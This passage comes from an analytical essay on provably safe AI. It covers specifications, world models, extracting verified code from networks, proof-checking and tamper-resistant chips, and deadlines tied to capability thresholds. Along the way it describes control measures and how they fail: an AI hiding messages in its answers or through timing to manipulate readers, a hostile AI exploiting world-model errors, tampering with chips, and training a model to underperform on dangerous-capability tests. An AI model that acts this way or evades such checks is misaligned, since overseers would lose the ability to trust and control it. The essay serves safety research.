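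Much of the argument about screening DNA orders comes from people meaning different things by it. Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, took it to mean predicting whether any given sequence would harm a human. He argued that this would take a physical simulation of the virus and the body over several years. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of a minimal cell of two billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, so simulating one body for a year would take about 10¹⁸ times as much work, before allowing for the larger size of human cells. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, said that the proposal asked for "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

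Omohundro replied that he and Tegmark had never proposed an automatic judge of which sequences are safe. A biosafety board would draw up a list of permitted sequences, and the machine would have to prove only that it makes nothing else. That proof would require no biology, but a researcher who designs a new sequence would have to wait for the board, and making new sequences is a large part of what such machines are for. The reply also seems to conflict with the 2023 paper, which says that AI for biochemical design would not synthesise anything unless it was "provably safe for humans".

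Ammann proposed a test between a fixed list and a simulated body. To show that a virus cannot infect people, she would pair each protein it encodes with each protein on the surface of human cells and model whether the pair could let the virus in. Each calculation covers a patch of membrane about 100 nanometres in radius. If no pair could let the virus in, it is harmless to humans, whatever else is true of the body. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, which have to enter cells to work.

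This answers Dickson's demand for a whole-body simulation, but the resulting guarantee is narrow. It covers only infection by viruses, and a toxin can do harm without infecting anyone. Dickson's other example, a sequence inserted directly into a cell's DNA with the gene-editing tool CRISPR, does not have to get past the membrane on its own. As a further step, Ammann proposes preparing an antibody against every dangerous protein and blocking the synthesis of those for which no antibody exists, though she accepts that this is too hard at present. Atlas Computing's proposed toxicity competition would have measured how well anyone can predict harms beyond viral infection.

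Critics and defenders largely agree that the approach is poorly suited to AI that gives advice. Dickson notes that the recipient of a chatbot's answer might post it online, put it in a speech or email it to a stranger, so the modeller would not know whose mind to model. Even a genuine photograph can mislead when someone shows it out of context. Ammann writes that guaranteed safe AI is not a promising approach for chatbots, because language is too open a domain. The plan therefore excludes the most widely used AI products.

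### Allowing for everything people might do

Most uses of AI involve people, even when the AI gives no advice. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both readable and highly accurate, and observe that an accurate one "would itself constitute an AGI". They propose instead to list a set of possible behaviours and have the verifier check that the system stays safe under every one, so that nobody has to predict what a person will do or how likely each behaviour is.

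A self-driving car shows what this costs. Imagine a pedestrian on the kerb, one metre from the car's path, who may step out at any moment at two metres per second. She reaches the path after T = 0.5 seconds. The car takes t = 0.2 seconds to react and then brakes at a = 8 m/s². To be sure of never running into her, it must at every distance be able either to stop short of her or to get past before she arrives. Its stopping distance is vt + v²/2a, and in the time she needs it can cover vT. There is no dangerous distance in between if

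vt + v²/2a ≤ vT, which means v ≤ 2a(T − t).

The car's top speed is then 4.8 m/s, or about 17 km/h, on any street with people on the pavement. If the modeller assumes that pedestrians step out at no more than one metre per second, T doubles and the limit rises to 46 km/h, but the guarantee no longer covers a running child. Modelling a smaller set of pedestrian behaviours makes the car fast enough to be useful, but the guarantee then holds only if people behave as the modeller expected.

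A reader can do almost anything with advice, including the worst thing possible. A verifier that accounts for every response would therefore reject nearly every sentence, and the guarantee would hold because the system would say almost nothing.

A superhuman AI might also hide messages in its answers to manipulate whoever reads them. As a defence, Ammann proposes requiring a proof that a solution is the only correct one. The AI can then either give that solution or decline, which conveys at most one bit per question. The sorting function with its counting condition meets this requirement, but an essay or a drug design does not, because many different ones would be acceptable. With 1,000 acceptable solutions, the choice among them can carry about ten bits. Where uniqueness isn't achievable, Ammann would accept a limit on how much information the choice can carry.

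One commenter on her post said that the AI might also send signals through its running time or energy use, and that nobody knows how many bits are safe. Another asked what share of valuable work would remain if AI could do only tasks with provably unique solutions, but nobody in the discussion offered a figure.

### How small errors in the model add up

The 2024 paper quantifies these worries with a lower bound of (1 − ε)ⁿ on the probability that the model is right at every step. Here ε is the highest chance that the model is wrong at any one step, and n is the number of steps.

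| Chance of error per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 99.0% | 90.5% | 37% |
| 0.0001 | 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% |
| 0.00001 | 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.0% |

Raising the bound over 1,000 steps from 37 to 99 per cent requires reducing ε from 0.001 to about 0.00001. A controller that acts once a second takes 1,000 steps in less than 17 minutes. Over a full day, its bound is 42 per cent even with ε at 0.00001. These are worst-case figures, since an error in the model need not lead to harm.

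The formula also requires ε to limit the chance of an error at each step given that the model has been right up to then. If ε limits only the overall chance of an error at each step, the errors might all fall in different runs, and the guaranteed chance of an error-free run drops to 1 − nε, which is zero when ε = 0.001 and n = 1,000.

To show by testing, with 95 per cent confidence, that ε is no more than 0.00001, engineers would need about 300,000 steps without an error, under the same conditions as in real use. The guarantee can therefore depend on a test result, with the usual weaknesses of testing. A hostile AI makes this worse because it can look for actions about which the model is wrong, so an average error rate no longer describes the actions it chooses.

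Dalrymple and colleagues suggest shorter deployments, in which the system shuts down or switches to a safe mode unless someone verifies it again. With ε = 0.001, a run of ten steps has a bound of 99 per cent, but a hundred such runs make 1,000 steps and bring the bound back to 37 per cent. Shorter runs therefore improve the overall bound only if errors are caught in between. If monitoring catches 99 of every 100 model errors before they do harm, and a backup takes over each time, the effective ε falls to 0.00001 and the bound for all 1,000 steps rises to 99 per cent.

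Ammann describes a design of this kind, the black-box simplex architecture, which pairs an advanced controller with a simple and cautious one:

1. The advanced controller proposes an action.
2. The verifier works out which states the system could reach over the next couple of steps.
3. If the cautious controller could bring the system back to safety from all of them, the action goes ahead.
4. If not, the cautious controller takes over while it still can.

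The verifier never has to predict far ahead or evaluate whether the advanced controller's long-term plan is good. That suits a power grid or an aircraft, which has a safe state to return to, but it would not help with a virus that has left the laboratory or a document that millions of people have read.

Hatfield-Dodds favoured monitoring but thought it would be pointless for anyone who really had a guarantee. Monitoring would still be useful, because the guarantee depends on the world model being right and a monitor can detect signs that it isn't. He is right, though, that a guarantee in this sense is weaker than the word suggests.

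### Objections about the physical world

Dickson's broadest objection is that a proof about symbols doesn't by itself establish safety in the world. The software that landed the *Perseverance* rover on Mars in 2021 passed formal checks for bugs, but nobody had a proof that the rover would land. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for roughly a fifth of the risk, so perfect software would still leave about four-fifths of it.

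Dickson also attacked the authors for promising a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe, a researcher, correctly replied online that the 2024 paper allows probabilistic specifications and asks for a limit on risk rather than zero risk. Dickson's description fits Tegmark and Omohundro better, since they write of systems that provably never escape and never invent bioweapons.

He also argues that a world model needs data about the starting state of whatever it describes. In 2024, scientists at Google finished mapping about a millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, a whole brain would fill 1.4 million petabytes. Ammann answers that only an exact prediction needs complete data, and that a model that predicts only "below 50 degrees" can do without it. Her example is Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot, which learned in a simulation. The bat's soft rubber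 was the hardest part to simulate. The engineers represented it with three extra springs, which was good enough for the robot to play matches against people.

The example doesn't fully support Ammann's argument. A crude model can be good enough for a game, where missing a ball loses only a point. But a safety guarantee needs a limit on the model's error, and Ammann notes that the springs came with no certified limit. She is still right that the answers to some safety questions don't depend on fine detail, but this has to be established for each question.

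Hatfield-Dodds complained that advocates describe closed, well-understood domains when asked whether the approach is feasible, but cite the dangers of near-future AI, which works in open domains, when asked why it matters. Ammann replies that many narrow guarantees add up. Verified power grids, water systems and supply chains would leave a rogue AI less to attack, even if nobody ever verified a chatbot. She also limits her claim to AI that is dangerous to deal with directly but cannot yet discover and exploit new physics. Her claim therefore avoids Yampolskiy's objection that humans cannot fully control a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. The limit also means that her guarantees would stop holding at some level of AI ability, which nobody can identify in advance.

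Dickson does not think AI itself could close the gap in time. He argues that experts have already spent millions of hours modelling physics and biology, and that AGI would merely add more experts, so only superintelligence would make a decisive difference. This underestimates how many experts AGI could add. Ten thousand copies of an expert-level AI, working without a break, would put in a million hours in about four days. His argument is stronger where thinking is not the bottleneck, because more copies of an AI would not make cells grow or patients recover faster.

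Hatfield-Dodds called the approach "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. A defender answered that less than a year had passed since the 2024 paper and that ARIA was funding projects that would test it. That answer was fair in early 2025, but it gets weaker with each year that passes without a guarantee about a physical system.

The bet on an unpickable lock, made under the post *Provably Safe AI*, was meant as such a test, but its own terms were hard to specify. Readers asked what counts as picking a lock, and whether it would include a robot arm taking the master key from Hatfield-Dodds's pocket and using it without damaging anything. One reader thought that this definition was a large part of the difficulty and that a trusted arbiter should settle disputes. If deciding whether a lock has failed requires an arbiter, a formal definition of harm to people is a long way off.

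### What can be written now

DNA screening appears three times in the table below because its difficulty depends on how much the guarantee has to cover. The entries in the middle group need a lot of expert labour of a kind AI is getting better at. Those in the last group also need facts that only experiments can supply, or agreement among people about what they want.

| Status in late 2026 | Specification | World model |
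|---|---|---|
| Available | Sorting, cryptography and login rules | The programming language and a list of what attackers can do |
| Available | A DNA machine makes only sequences on an approved list | None for biology; a model of the machine |
| Available | An aircraft or robot stays within set limits | Engineers' models of a known or controlled setting |
| Waiting for better AI | What a large existing program is supposed to do | How its users and other programs rely on it |
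| Waiting for better AI | A power grid or supply chain stays within safe limits | A sound model of the network, with honest limits on error |
| Waiting for better AI | A virus cannot enter human cells | Interactions between viral proteins and cell surfaces |
| Nobody has shown that better AI is enough | A DNA sequence does no harm of any kind | Human physiology, including what nobody has yet measured |
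| Nobody has shown that better AI is enough | A chatbot gives no harmful advice | What readers will do with the answers |
| Nobody has shown that better AI is enough | An AI system does what humanity wants | Society as a whole, including how it responds to the AI |

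## Checking whether neural networks can be replaced by proved code on hardware that runs nothing else

Even with good specifications and world models, Tegmark and Omohundro's plan needs two more steps. AI has to replace neural networks with proved code, and that code has to run on hardware that runs nothing else. The plan of Dalrymple and colleagues could in principle work without either step.

### Why only one plan needs both steps

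The 2024 framework checks a network's outputs, so the network itself can remain opaque. For example, a checker programmed with the rules of chess can confirm that a network's move is legal without examining how the network chose it. It can also confirm a forced checkmate in three moves by following about 30 × 30 = 900 lines of play, if the opponent has about 30 legal replies each time and the network supplies its answer to each.

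Replacing a chess-playing network with proved code would require writing down how it plays. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that this may be harder than checking its moves, because the rules of chess are simpler than any good way of playing it. But most good moves don't force a checkmate, and no short check shows that a quiet opening move is sound. Their framework has the same weakness wherever nobody can write a good world model. They accept that extracting the network's method might be easier in those cases, and say that only experience in each field can show which approach is easier.

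Developers who want to comply can do without hardware that runs only proved code, but that hardware is needed to stop other people from running a network without its verifier. Tegmark and Omohundro note that when Meta gave academic researchers access to a language model, its weights (the trained numbers) leaked within a week. People with bad intentions can run such a model on any suitable computer they can get. If chips ran only proved code, a stolen or open model would be useless to them. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that technical solutions are not enough unless the whole world adopts them, but their paper mostly covers the technical side.

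### Two ways to turn a network into code

Tegmark and Omohundro argue that neural networks are powerful because of how they learn. A small change to one of a network's numbers changes its error only slightly, so a training algorithm can calculate which way to adjust every number at once. This doesn't work for Python programs, because changing one character usually breaks them. The network loses this advantage once training is over, and Tegmark and Omohundro expect that ordinary software could then do the same job just as efficiently.

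The program that replaces a network needs parts with separate purposes and quantities that mean something, such as "the largest number so far", so that a prover can establish a fact about each part and combine those facts. A network is already a program in a trivial sense, because a programmer can write its repeated multiplications and additions in a few hundred lines plus a file of several billion constants. But that program would not help a prover show why the answers are right.

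One route is for the AI to write out what it has learned as code. Language models already write code, and if a specification exists, a checker can reject any code that violates it, but it can't detect whether the AI has left something out. If a medical AI left out half of what it had learned about drug interactions, the program might meet its specification and still be much worse at medicine than the network. This route may also require an AI at the level of AGI, which would be too late for the plan.

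In the other route, a second AI does the job by examining the first with mechanistic interpretability. This approach doesn't depend on the first AI's honesty or self-knowledge. Tegmark and Omohundro call it "artificial neuroscience". It has big advantages over ordinary neuroscience because researchers can record the activity of every artificial neuron, read the strength of every connection, and build simpler networks to test their ideas.

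### What researchers have extracted so far

Tegmark's group tried the second route soon after the 2023 paper. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, described a program called MIPS that turns small networks into Python without human help. They used recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and carry a memory, the hidden state, from each item to the next. MIPS works in four steps:

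1. It trains networks of different sizes on a task and looks for the smallest that answers every test question correctly.
2. It simplifies the network by transforming its numbers in ways that leave its behaviour unchanged, and rounds those that are very close to whole numbers.
3. It groups the hidden states into clusters and labels each cluster with bits or whole numbers.
4. It searches for the simplest formulas that lead from one label to the next, and writes them as a Python program.

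The hidden states of a network trained to add binary numbers formed four clusters, as two bits would produce. One bit was the digit of the answer and the other was the carry. Let c and d be the next digits to add and b the old carry. MIPS found that the new digit is 1 when an odd number of the three are 1, and the new carry is 1 when b + c + d is greater than 1. The network had learned this method, which is taught in school, from examples alone. The researchers then used Dafny to prove that the resulting program adds any two binary numbers correctly, including those it was never tested on.

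That one example includes every step from an opaque network to proved code, and the program is about a dozen lines long. The proof took manual work that today's AI could probably do.

MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks, such as adding up the last five numbers in a list. GPT-4 Turbo, which saw examples and had three attempts at each task, solved 30. Both solved 19 of the same tasks, so MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo missed. Language models have improved so much since January 2024 that the comparison is now mainly of historical interest. The sample also favoured MIPS, because Michaud and colleagues had dropped every task their networks could not learn perfectly.

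MIPS failed on some networks because they were too noisy for it to label every state correctly. It failed on others because they stored information as continuous quantities, for example when finding the most common number in a list, and MIPS could handle only discrete states. MIPS also does not scale. To label clusters that represent b bits, it tries every possible assignment, of which there are (2ᵇ)!, or 24 for two bits, 40,320 for three and about 20 trillion for four. Larger networks therefore need a different method as well as a faster computer.

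Two years later, another group extracted programs from transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) first translates the entire network into a programming language whose operations match those of a transformer. It then removes whatever makes little difference to the network's answers and replaces learned components with simple standard ones where possible.

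The first step alone would produce an enormous program. In their construction, a layer with H attention heads (the components that gather information from earlier in the text) turns k variables into (H + 1)k + 1. The program starts with two variables, one for the symbols and one for their positions. The smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2 has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so by this count its full translation would need about 50 trillion variables. Huang and colleagues avoid writing out the full program by expanding and pruning it in stages.

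They tested the method on small models in the style of GPT-2, trained on tasks such as copying a sequence, matching brackets and finding the most common symbol, which resembles the tasks MIPS had failed on. The method often produced short, readable programs from models that still worked on inputs longer than those in their training. It failed on the others, which Huang and colleagues suggest rely on more tangled mechanisms. If so, some networks contain no short program for even a more capable AI to find.

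An extraction counted as faithful if the program gave the same answers as the model on at least 90 per cent of inputs. A program that differs from the network on one input in ten can still be safe, because the proof is about the program. If the program meets a good specification, the differences affect only how useful it is. Where nobody can write a specification, agreement with the network is the only evidence that the program works, and 90 per cent is far too low for anything dangerous.

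Both experiments used small networks on tasks with exact answers. They show that the approach works in principle, but are far from replacing a commercial language model. Huang and colleagues' method also relies on a way of representing positions in a text that most current language models no longer use.

### Does extraction get easier as AI gets smarter?

In his November 2025 talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark conjectured that the more intelligent a network is, the larger the share of its knowledge that can be extracted. If he is right, progress in AI would help the plan as much as threaten it, because the most dangerous systems would also be the easiest to replace with proved code.

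He supported this by arguing that cats can't write programs, people can write down a modest fraction of what they know, and a superintelligence should be very good at it. This is weak evidence, since cats also lack language. Progress in vericoding fits the conjecture but doesn't test it, because in those experiments the AI starts from a specification that people wrote, whereas extraction starts from a skill hidden in a network's numbers. Huang and colleagues' results offer some indirect support, because the models that generalised better were the ones that yielded programs. But Huang and colleagues used an outside tool, and coping with longer lists is a very small part of intelligence.

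Even if the conjecture is true, the amount of knowledge that can't be extracted from the network could grow. Suppose a network has 100 units of knowledge and can write out 10 of them as code, while its successor has 1,000 and can write out 500. The share written out rises from 10 to 50 per cent, but the amount left in the network rises from 90 units to 500. A company that deployed only the code would give up more knowledge than before, so it would have a stronger reason to run the network itself.

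A direct test would be to train a series of increasingly capable networks on the same task, extract a program from each, and measure how much of the network's performance the program keeps. Tegmark and Omohundro proposed something close to this in 2023. They wanted a large collection of networks trained on the output of known algorithms, such as a standard sorting method, so that researchers could check whether a tool recovers the algorithm. That would measure progress on problems with a short solution, but it would be less informative about skills for which nobody knows whether one exists.

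### Recognising a face

Image recognition may be such a skill. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a list of research priorities from a conference of AI scientists, observes that a physicist could usually program a rocket-steering algorithm she had discovered, but not the method by which she recognises her mother. Tegmark, who helped coordinate the document, said in his talk that if Yoshua Bengio invented a way to fly a rocket to a space station, people would ask him to write the code instead of putting him at the controls. Rocket steering is a favourable example because the laws of motion are short.

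A black-and-white photograph of only 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades of grey, can take about 10²⁴⁰⁸² forms. The physicist's brain can recognise the ones that show her mother, in different light, from different angles and at different ages. There may be a compact program that does the same. But recognition may instead depend on thousands of weak clues, each with its own weight, and then the extracted code would be the same network rewritten in another notation.

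Even after a perfect extraction, it would be unclear what to prove, because a face is as hard to specify in pixels as a pedestrian is. A prover could establish, for example, that a slight change in brightness never changes the program's answer, but not that the original answer was right.

Song and colleagues describe extraction as a form of capability reduction, because an AI will be able to turn only some of its knowledge into verified code. They also note that guarantees can cover only some modules of a system. A self-driving car could keep a neural network to detect pedestrians and use verified code to control its speed and brakes. The guarantee for the whole car would depend on how often the network misses a pedestrian, which engineers have to estimate by testing.

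Several detectors can reduce that risk. Dalrymple and colleagues give the rule that if two components each fail at most once in n cases, and their failures are independent, they fail together at most once in n² cases. If a camera and a laser scanner each miss one pedestrian in 10,000, both would miss one in 100 million. But thick fog could blind both at once, so their failures would not be independent and the calculation would not apply.

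Tegmark and Omohundro say that powerful deployed systems will "generally" not be neural networks, which leaves room for a design in which proved code controls everything an unproved network can do. This design complicates the hardware, because a chip that runs only proved code would have to accept the network as well.

### What a proof-checking chip has to do

A graphics processor of the kind Tegmark and Omohundro propose would run a program only if a checker accepted a proof that the program meets the specification the processor enforces. The operating system would store the result and check the proof again only if someone changed the program. Because of this, and because a checker can be a few hundred lines long, checking proofs is the easy part of the design.

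The hard part is stopping the chip's owner from opening it and disconnecting the checker. In the proposals, sensors detect changes in temperature, pressure, radiation and electric or magnetic fields that might indicate an attack, and the device then erases its cryptographic keys. The chip uses its private key to sign messages, such as a statement about which program it has run, and other machines can check the signature. Once that key is erased, no one can use the chip to make false statements that others would believe.

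A chip can still compute after its key is erased, which might be enough for an attacker who only wants computing power and doesn't need others to trust the chip. A stronger response is to destroy the chip as well, but Tegmark and Omohundro note that this would let anyone who can set off the sensors disable the hardware. A heatwave or a technician's mistake might also set them off. More sensitive sensors will more often destroy chips that nobody has attacked.

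Attackers can also tamper with a chip while it is being made. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a demonstration in which researchers hid a tiny capacitor in a chip. Each use of a rare instruction charged the capacitor a little, and when it was full it opened a back door. A proof about the intended circuit would not reveal the capacitor, which was not part of that circuit, so someone has to compare the finished chip with the design.

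Some of the components already exist. Apple builds a Secure Enclave into its chips to store keys and encrypt data, and Intel has offered similar features. But Tegmark and Omohundro want proof that the sensors would detect every physically possible attack up to a given strength. That proof would need the physical models they left as an unsolved problem, and a model of everything an attacker might do to the chip.

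### Simpler restrictions

Chips could enforce other rules much sooner, because those rules don't require any proof about how an AI behaves. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest several, and each depends on some part of the chip that an attacker would try to feed false information.

| Restriction | How it works | What an attacker might try |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | The program stops running on a set date | Turning back the chip's clock |
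| Location limit | The chip works only in permitted places | Faking the signals it uses to find its position |
| Token supply | The chip needs a steady supply of digital tokens from a regulator or other issuer | Stealing or forging tokens |
| Kill switch | The tokens expire quickly, so the issuer can stop every chip by withholding new ones | Stockpiling tokens, or blocking their delivery to shut down other people's chips |

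A location limit can use satellite navigation, as Tegmark and Omohundro propose, or trusted landmarks. A landmark sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it and sends it back. If the answer arrives within a thousandth of a second, the chip is at most 150 kilometres away, because no signal travels faster than light. An attacker could move the chip undetected only by leaving a copy of its key near the landmark, so the check depends on nobody being able to extract the key.

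The main choice with tokens is how long they last. If they last a day, the issuer can stop every chip within a day, but a day's breakdown at the issuer also cuts off the chips in every hospital and laboratory that uses them. If they last three months, users are safer from breakdowns, but a rogue AI could keep running for up to three months.

These restrictions control where a chip works and for how long, but not what it computes. An AI could still design a pathogen on a licensed chip in a permitted place. The restrictions would nevertheless help people enforce other rules, and could slow AI development while the rest of the plan caught up.

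### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

The most detailed proposal for such hardware is *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), a report that ARIA commissioned. It develops an idea of Dalrymple's, and Dalrymple and Ammann are co-authors. The report proposes sealing each AI chip, or a group of chips, in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, simpler processor. This guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world and can read everything that goes in or out.

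Guarantee processors could confirm, for example, that a company trained a model with less than an agreed amount of computation. Each would keep a signed record of the work its chip had done. Together they would add up the records and publish only whether the total was under the limit, so competitors would learn nothing else about the model. They could also enforce rules, such as requiring a licence for large training runs. Each processor would block its chip unless the owner regularly installed updates, perhaps every three months.

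This differs from a chip that runs only proved code. Petrie and colleagues focus mainly on facts that a processor can observe, such as the amount of computation. Since the guarantee processor is programmable, it could probably run a proof checker once there were proofs worth checking. Manufacturers could therefore install the hardware before the other steps were finished.

Rules about a model's abilities would be harder to enforce. Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips could stop a training run if the model scored too high on a test of dangerous abilities. But they say that preventing a developer from training the model to do badly on the test is a very difficult open problem.

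They are confident that some version is technically feasible and think the main components could be developed "in the coming years", but early versions might be less secure and support only simpler rules. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (June 2025) still called the modules "conceptual". It recommended pursuing simpler measures in parallel, including offline licensing, under which a chip needs a valid licence to keep working.

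Petrie and colleagues expect much of the funding for development to come from two existing sources of demand. Companies already want chips that keep their models and data secret, and in April 2025 chipmakers were extending this protection from single chips to groups of chips. The other source was American export policy, through a framework announced in January 2025 that would have required extensive security measures at some foreign data centres from 2026. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the framework, so this source proved less dependable than the first.

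### What faster AI can and cannot speed up

AI can help most with design and proof. Models that can verify Signal's cryptography should also help verify the logic of a small guarantee processor and its software. Petrie and colleagues want the design to be open to everyone, so many teams could check it at once.

Engineers have to test the enclosure by building samples and attacking them with drills, heat and chemicals to see whether the sensors respond. An AI can suggest attacks, but it can't learn how a sample reacts until a factory has made one. Each weakness may require a new design and another round of manufacturing.

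The new chips then have to replace the old ones. This example assumes that every new AI chip enforces the rules from a certain day and that each chip stays in use for six years. If sales had been constant, one-sixth of the old chips would retire each year. If sales had been doubling every year, most of the old chips would be nearly new when the rule began, so they would retire much more slowly.

| Years after the rule begins | Old chips still in use, constant sales | Old chips still in use, sales doubling yearly | Old chips as a share of all chips, sales doubling yearly |
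|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 98% | 49% |
| 3 | 50% | 89% | 11% |
| 5 | 17% | 51% | 2% |
| 6 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When sales are doubling, old chips soon become a small share of the total, although nearly nine in ten still work after three years. If only the largest data centres can train a dangerous model, the rule becomes effective within a few years, because most computing power will be in new chips. But if a dangerous model can run on a few hundred chips, there will be plenty of old ones for the full six years. Owners might also keep them longer, since unrestricted chips would become more valuable once nobody could buy new ones.

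Faster design would shorten the total time only to a limited extent. Suppose design and proof take three years, manufacturing and testing take two, and replacing old chips takes six, for a total of eleven years. If AI made design and proof ten times faster, the total would fall to 8.3 years. To save more time, governments could buy back old chips or require owners to register them. Engineers might also be able to add guarantee processors to existing chips, since *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* describes a version that attaches as a separate device. Owners would still have to hand over their chips for the work.

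Agreement between countries may take longest, because each government would need to believe that no other had hidden a back door in the hardware. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests publishing the design of the guarantee processor and comparing it with physical scans of randomly selected chips. If one chip in 100 had a back door and the scans never missed one, inspectors would need to scan about 300 chips for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. If only one in 1,000 had a back door, they would need to scan about 3,000.

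Governments would also have to decide who sets the rules. Petrie and colleagues mention arrangements that range from control by the chip's owner alone to a vote among a group of states. They argue that the hardware would make agreement easier, because countries could check each other's promises without revealing secrets. But the hardware can verify only work done on chips that have it. A government could truthfully show that none of those chips had trained a forbidden model while it trained one on older chips, so its rivals would need another way to find out how many old chips it had.

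## Working out whether the tools arrive before the AI they are meant to control

Replacing old chips could take six years however well AI writes proofs, and whether a plan can afford those years depends on when AI becomes dangerous. All the schedules rest on the same argument, which none of the documents sets out in full:

1. The work needs AI with a certain ability, such as proving large programs correct.
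2. AI gains that ability before it becomes too dangerous to manage without the finished tools.
3. The time in between is long enough for the remaining steps.
4. People can safely use the AI that does the work.

Let C be the date when AI gains the ability, L the time the remaining steps take, and D the date when AI becomes too dangerous. The plan finishes in time if

C + L ≤ D.

Faster AI progress brings both C and D forward, but it shortens only the part of L that AI can do. Suppose D comes four years after C, and the remaining steps are one year of design and two years of manufacturing. The plan then finishes a year before D. If AI progress and the design work both go twice as fast, D comes only two years after C, but the remaining steps still take two and a half years, so the plan finishes six months after D.

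### Needing AGI to prepare for AGI

In Tegmark and Omohundro's plan, the tools might arrive after the AI they are meant to control, because an AI may have to reach AGI level before it can write out what its own network has learned.

If a second AI examines the first, the first doesn't need to understand itself, but the second may still have to be very capable. Tegmark and Omohundro hoped for a revolution in interpretability once "powerful" AI took over the work. If that means AGI, the tools may still arrive after the AI they are meant to control. The two extraction methods described earlier are mildly encouraging because both follow fixed procedures and need no advanced AI. But they worked only on small networks, and nobody knows what it would take to do the same for a commercial language model.

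Specifications raise a similar problem. Tegmark and Omohundro want people to write them with help from AGI, but the controls are supposed to be ready before AGI exists. This may not matter for narrow rules, since current models can already suggest drafts and look for missing cases. But nobody knows how capable an AI would have to be to help specify a rule such as "do not harm people".

World models may also come too late. Dalrymple and colleagues disagree with critics who think the world is too complex to model. They argue that the worst scenarios involve AI that can carry out complicated plans reliably, and that if AI can do that, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This is a fair argument that such models can exist, but they might arrive only with the dangerous AI. An AI that can predict how a whole society would respond to its actions has the knowledge a verifier needs,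 and could also use it to manipulate that society. Models of narrower systems, such as power grids, could come earlier.

Atlas Computing avoided the problem by planning around the models of 2024. But it had the earliest deadline, because it wanted better software in place before AI became good at attacking it. On 1 September 2026, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the level above High. Atlas had not announced a finished specification tool by its last update, in November 2025. The work is probably late by Atlas's own deadline, but it is still useful because each newly verified program leaves attackers one fewer target.

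Astra's rating also shows that D can differ by capability. Tegmark and Omohundro expected every AGI to hack as well as the best human hackers, but AI can become dangerously good at hacking well before it matches people at everything else.

### Whether ASL-4 can still serve as a deadline

In the 2024 framework paper, the preparatory work starts with an ASL-3 system, and a prover that stays below ASL-4 does near-expert work. Anthropic has since changed the scale so much that nobody can apply this test as written. The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records the main steps:

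- In October 2024, five months after the framework paper, "ASL" stopped referring to models and came to mean only sets of safeguards.
- In March 2025, Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for each level by the time it had built models at the level below.
- In February 2026, it rewrote the whole policy. It now uses the levels only for safeguards on existing models and no longer uses them to plan for future ones.

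Anthropic (2026) said it had deliberately left ASL-4 and higher levels "largely undefined", hoping to fill them in later. It had also found thresholds much harder to apply than expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. It supported a longer laboratory trial, but such studies take so long that more powerful models are out before they finish. Any plan that uses a capability threshold as its deadline has this problem, because people may not know they have crossed the threshold until well afterwards.

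The old scale could also have extended the deadline. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic originally committed to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. Late safeguards for ASL-4 should therefore have delayed ASL-4 models, at least at Anthropic. Under its current policy, Anthropic commits to a delay only in certain circumstances, for example if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similarly capable model.

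The closest substitute for ASL-4 is probably Anthropic's threshold for automated research. Its models cross this threshold if they could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. They also cross it if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly in large part because of automated research, and the trend seems likely to lead to further acceleration. Doubling means making two years of progress in one, so if a normal year's progress is equivalent to having nine times as much computing power, a year at the doubled rate is equivalent to having 81 times as much (9 × 9).

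Anthropic may already have crossed the threshold. METR, a nonprofit that assesses the abilities of AI systems, spent 11 weeks investigating the company. It found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Anthropic had written in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

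The other way to cross the threshold, replacing the entire research staff, is still some way off. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that METR had found AI could not make the most important contributions to training on its own. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own assessment within weeks.

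If the research threshold stands in for ASL-4, there were about 18 months to put the framework into practice, from May 2025, when Anthropic introduced ASL-3 safeguards for some of its models, to November 2026, when the METR report appeared. During that time, AI became good enough to verify the core of Signal's cryptography, but nobody produced a verified model of human physiology or of anything similarly complex. On this reading, the interval was long enough for proofs about some important software but too short for the framework's more ambitious applications.

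However, AI does not become uncontrollable the day it crosses a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that Anthropic's models of July 2026 had already passed an early-warning threshold, but agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from those models was low. The true D may therefore be later than any of these thresholds, though nobody knows by how much.

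### Who writes the proofs, and whether their motives matter

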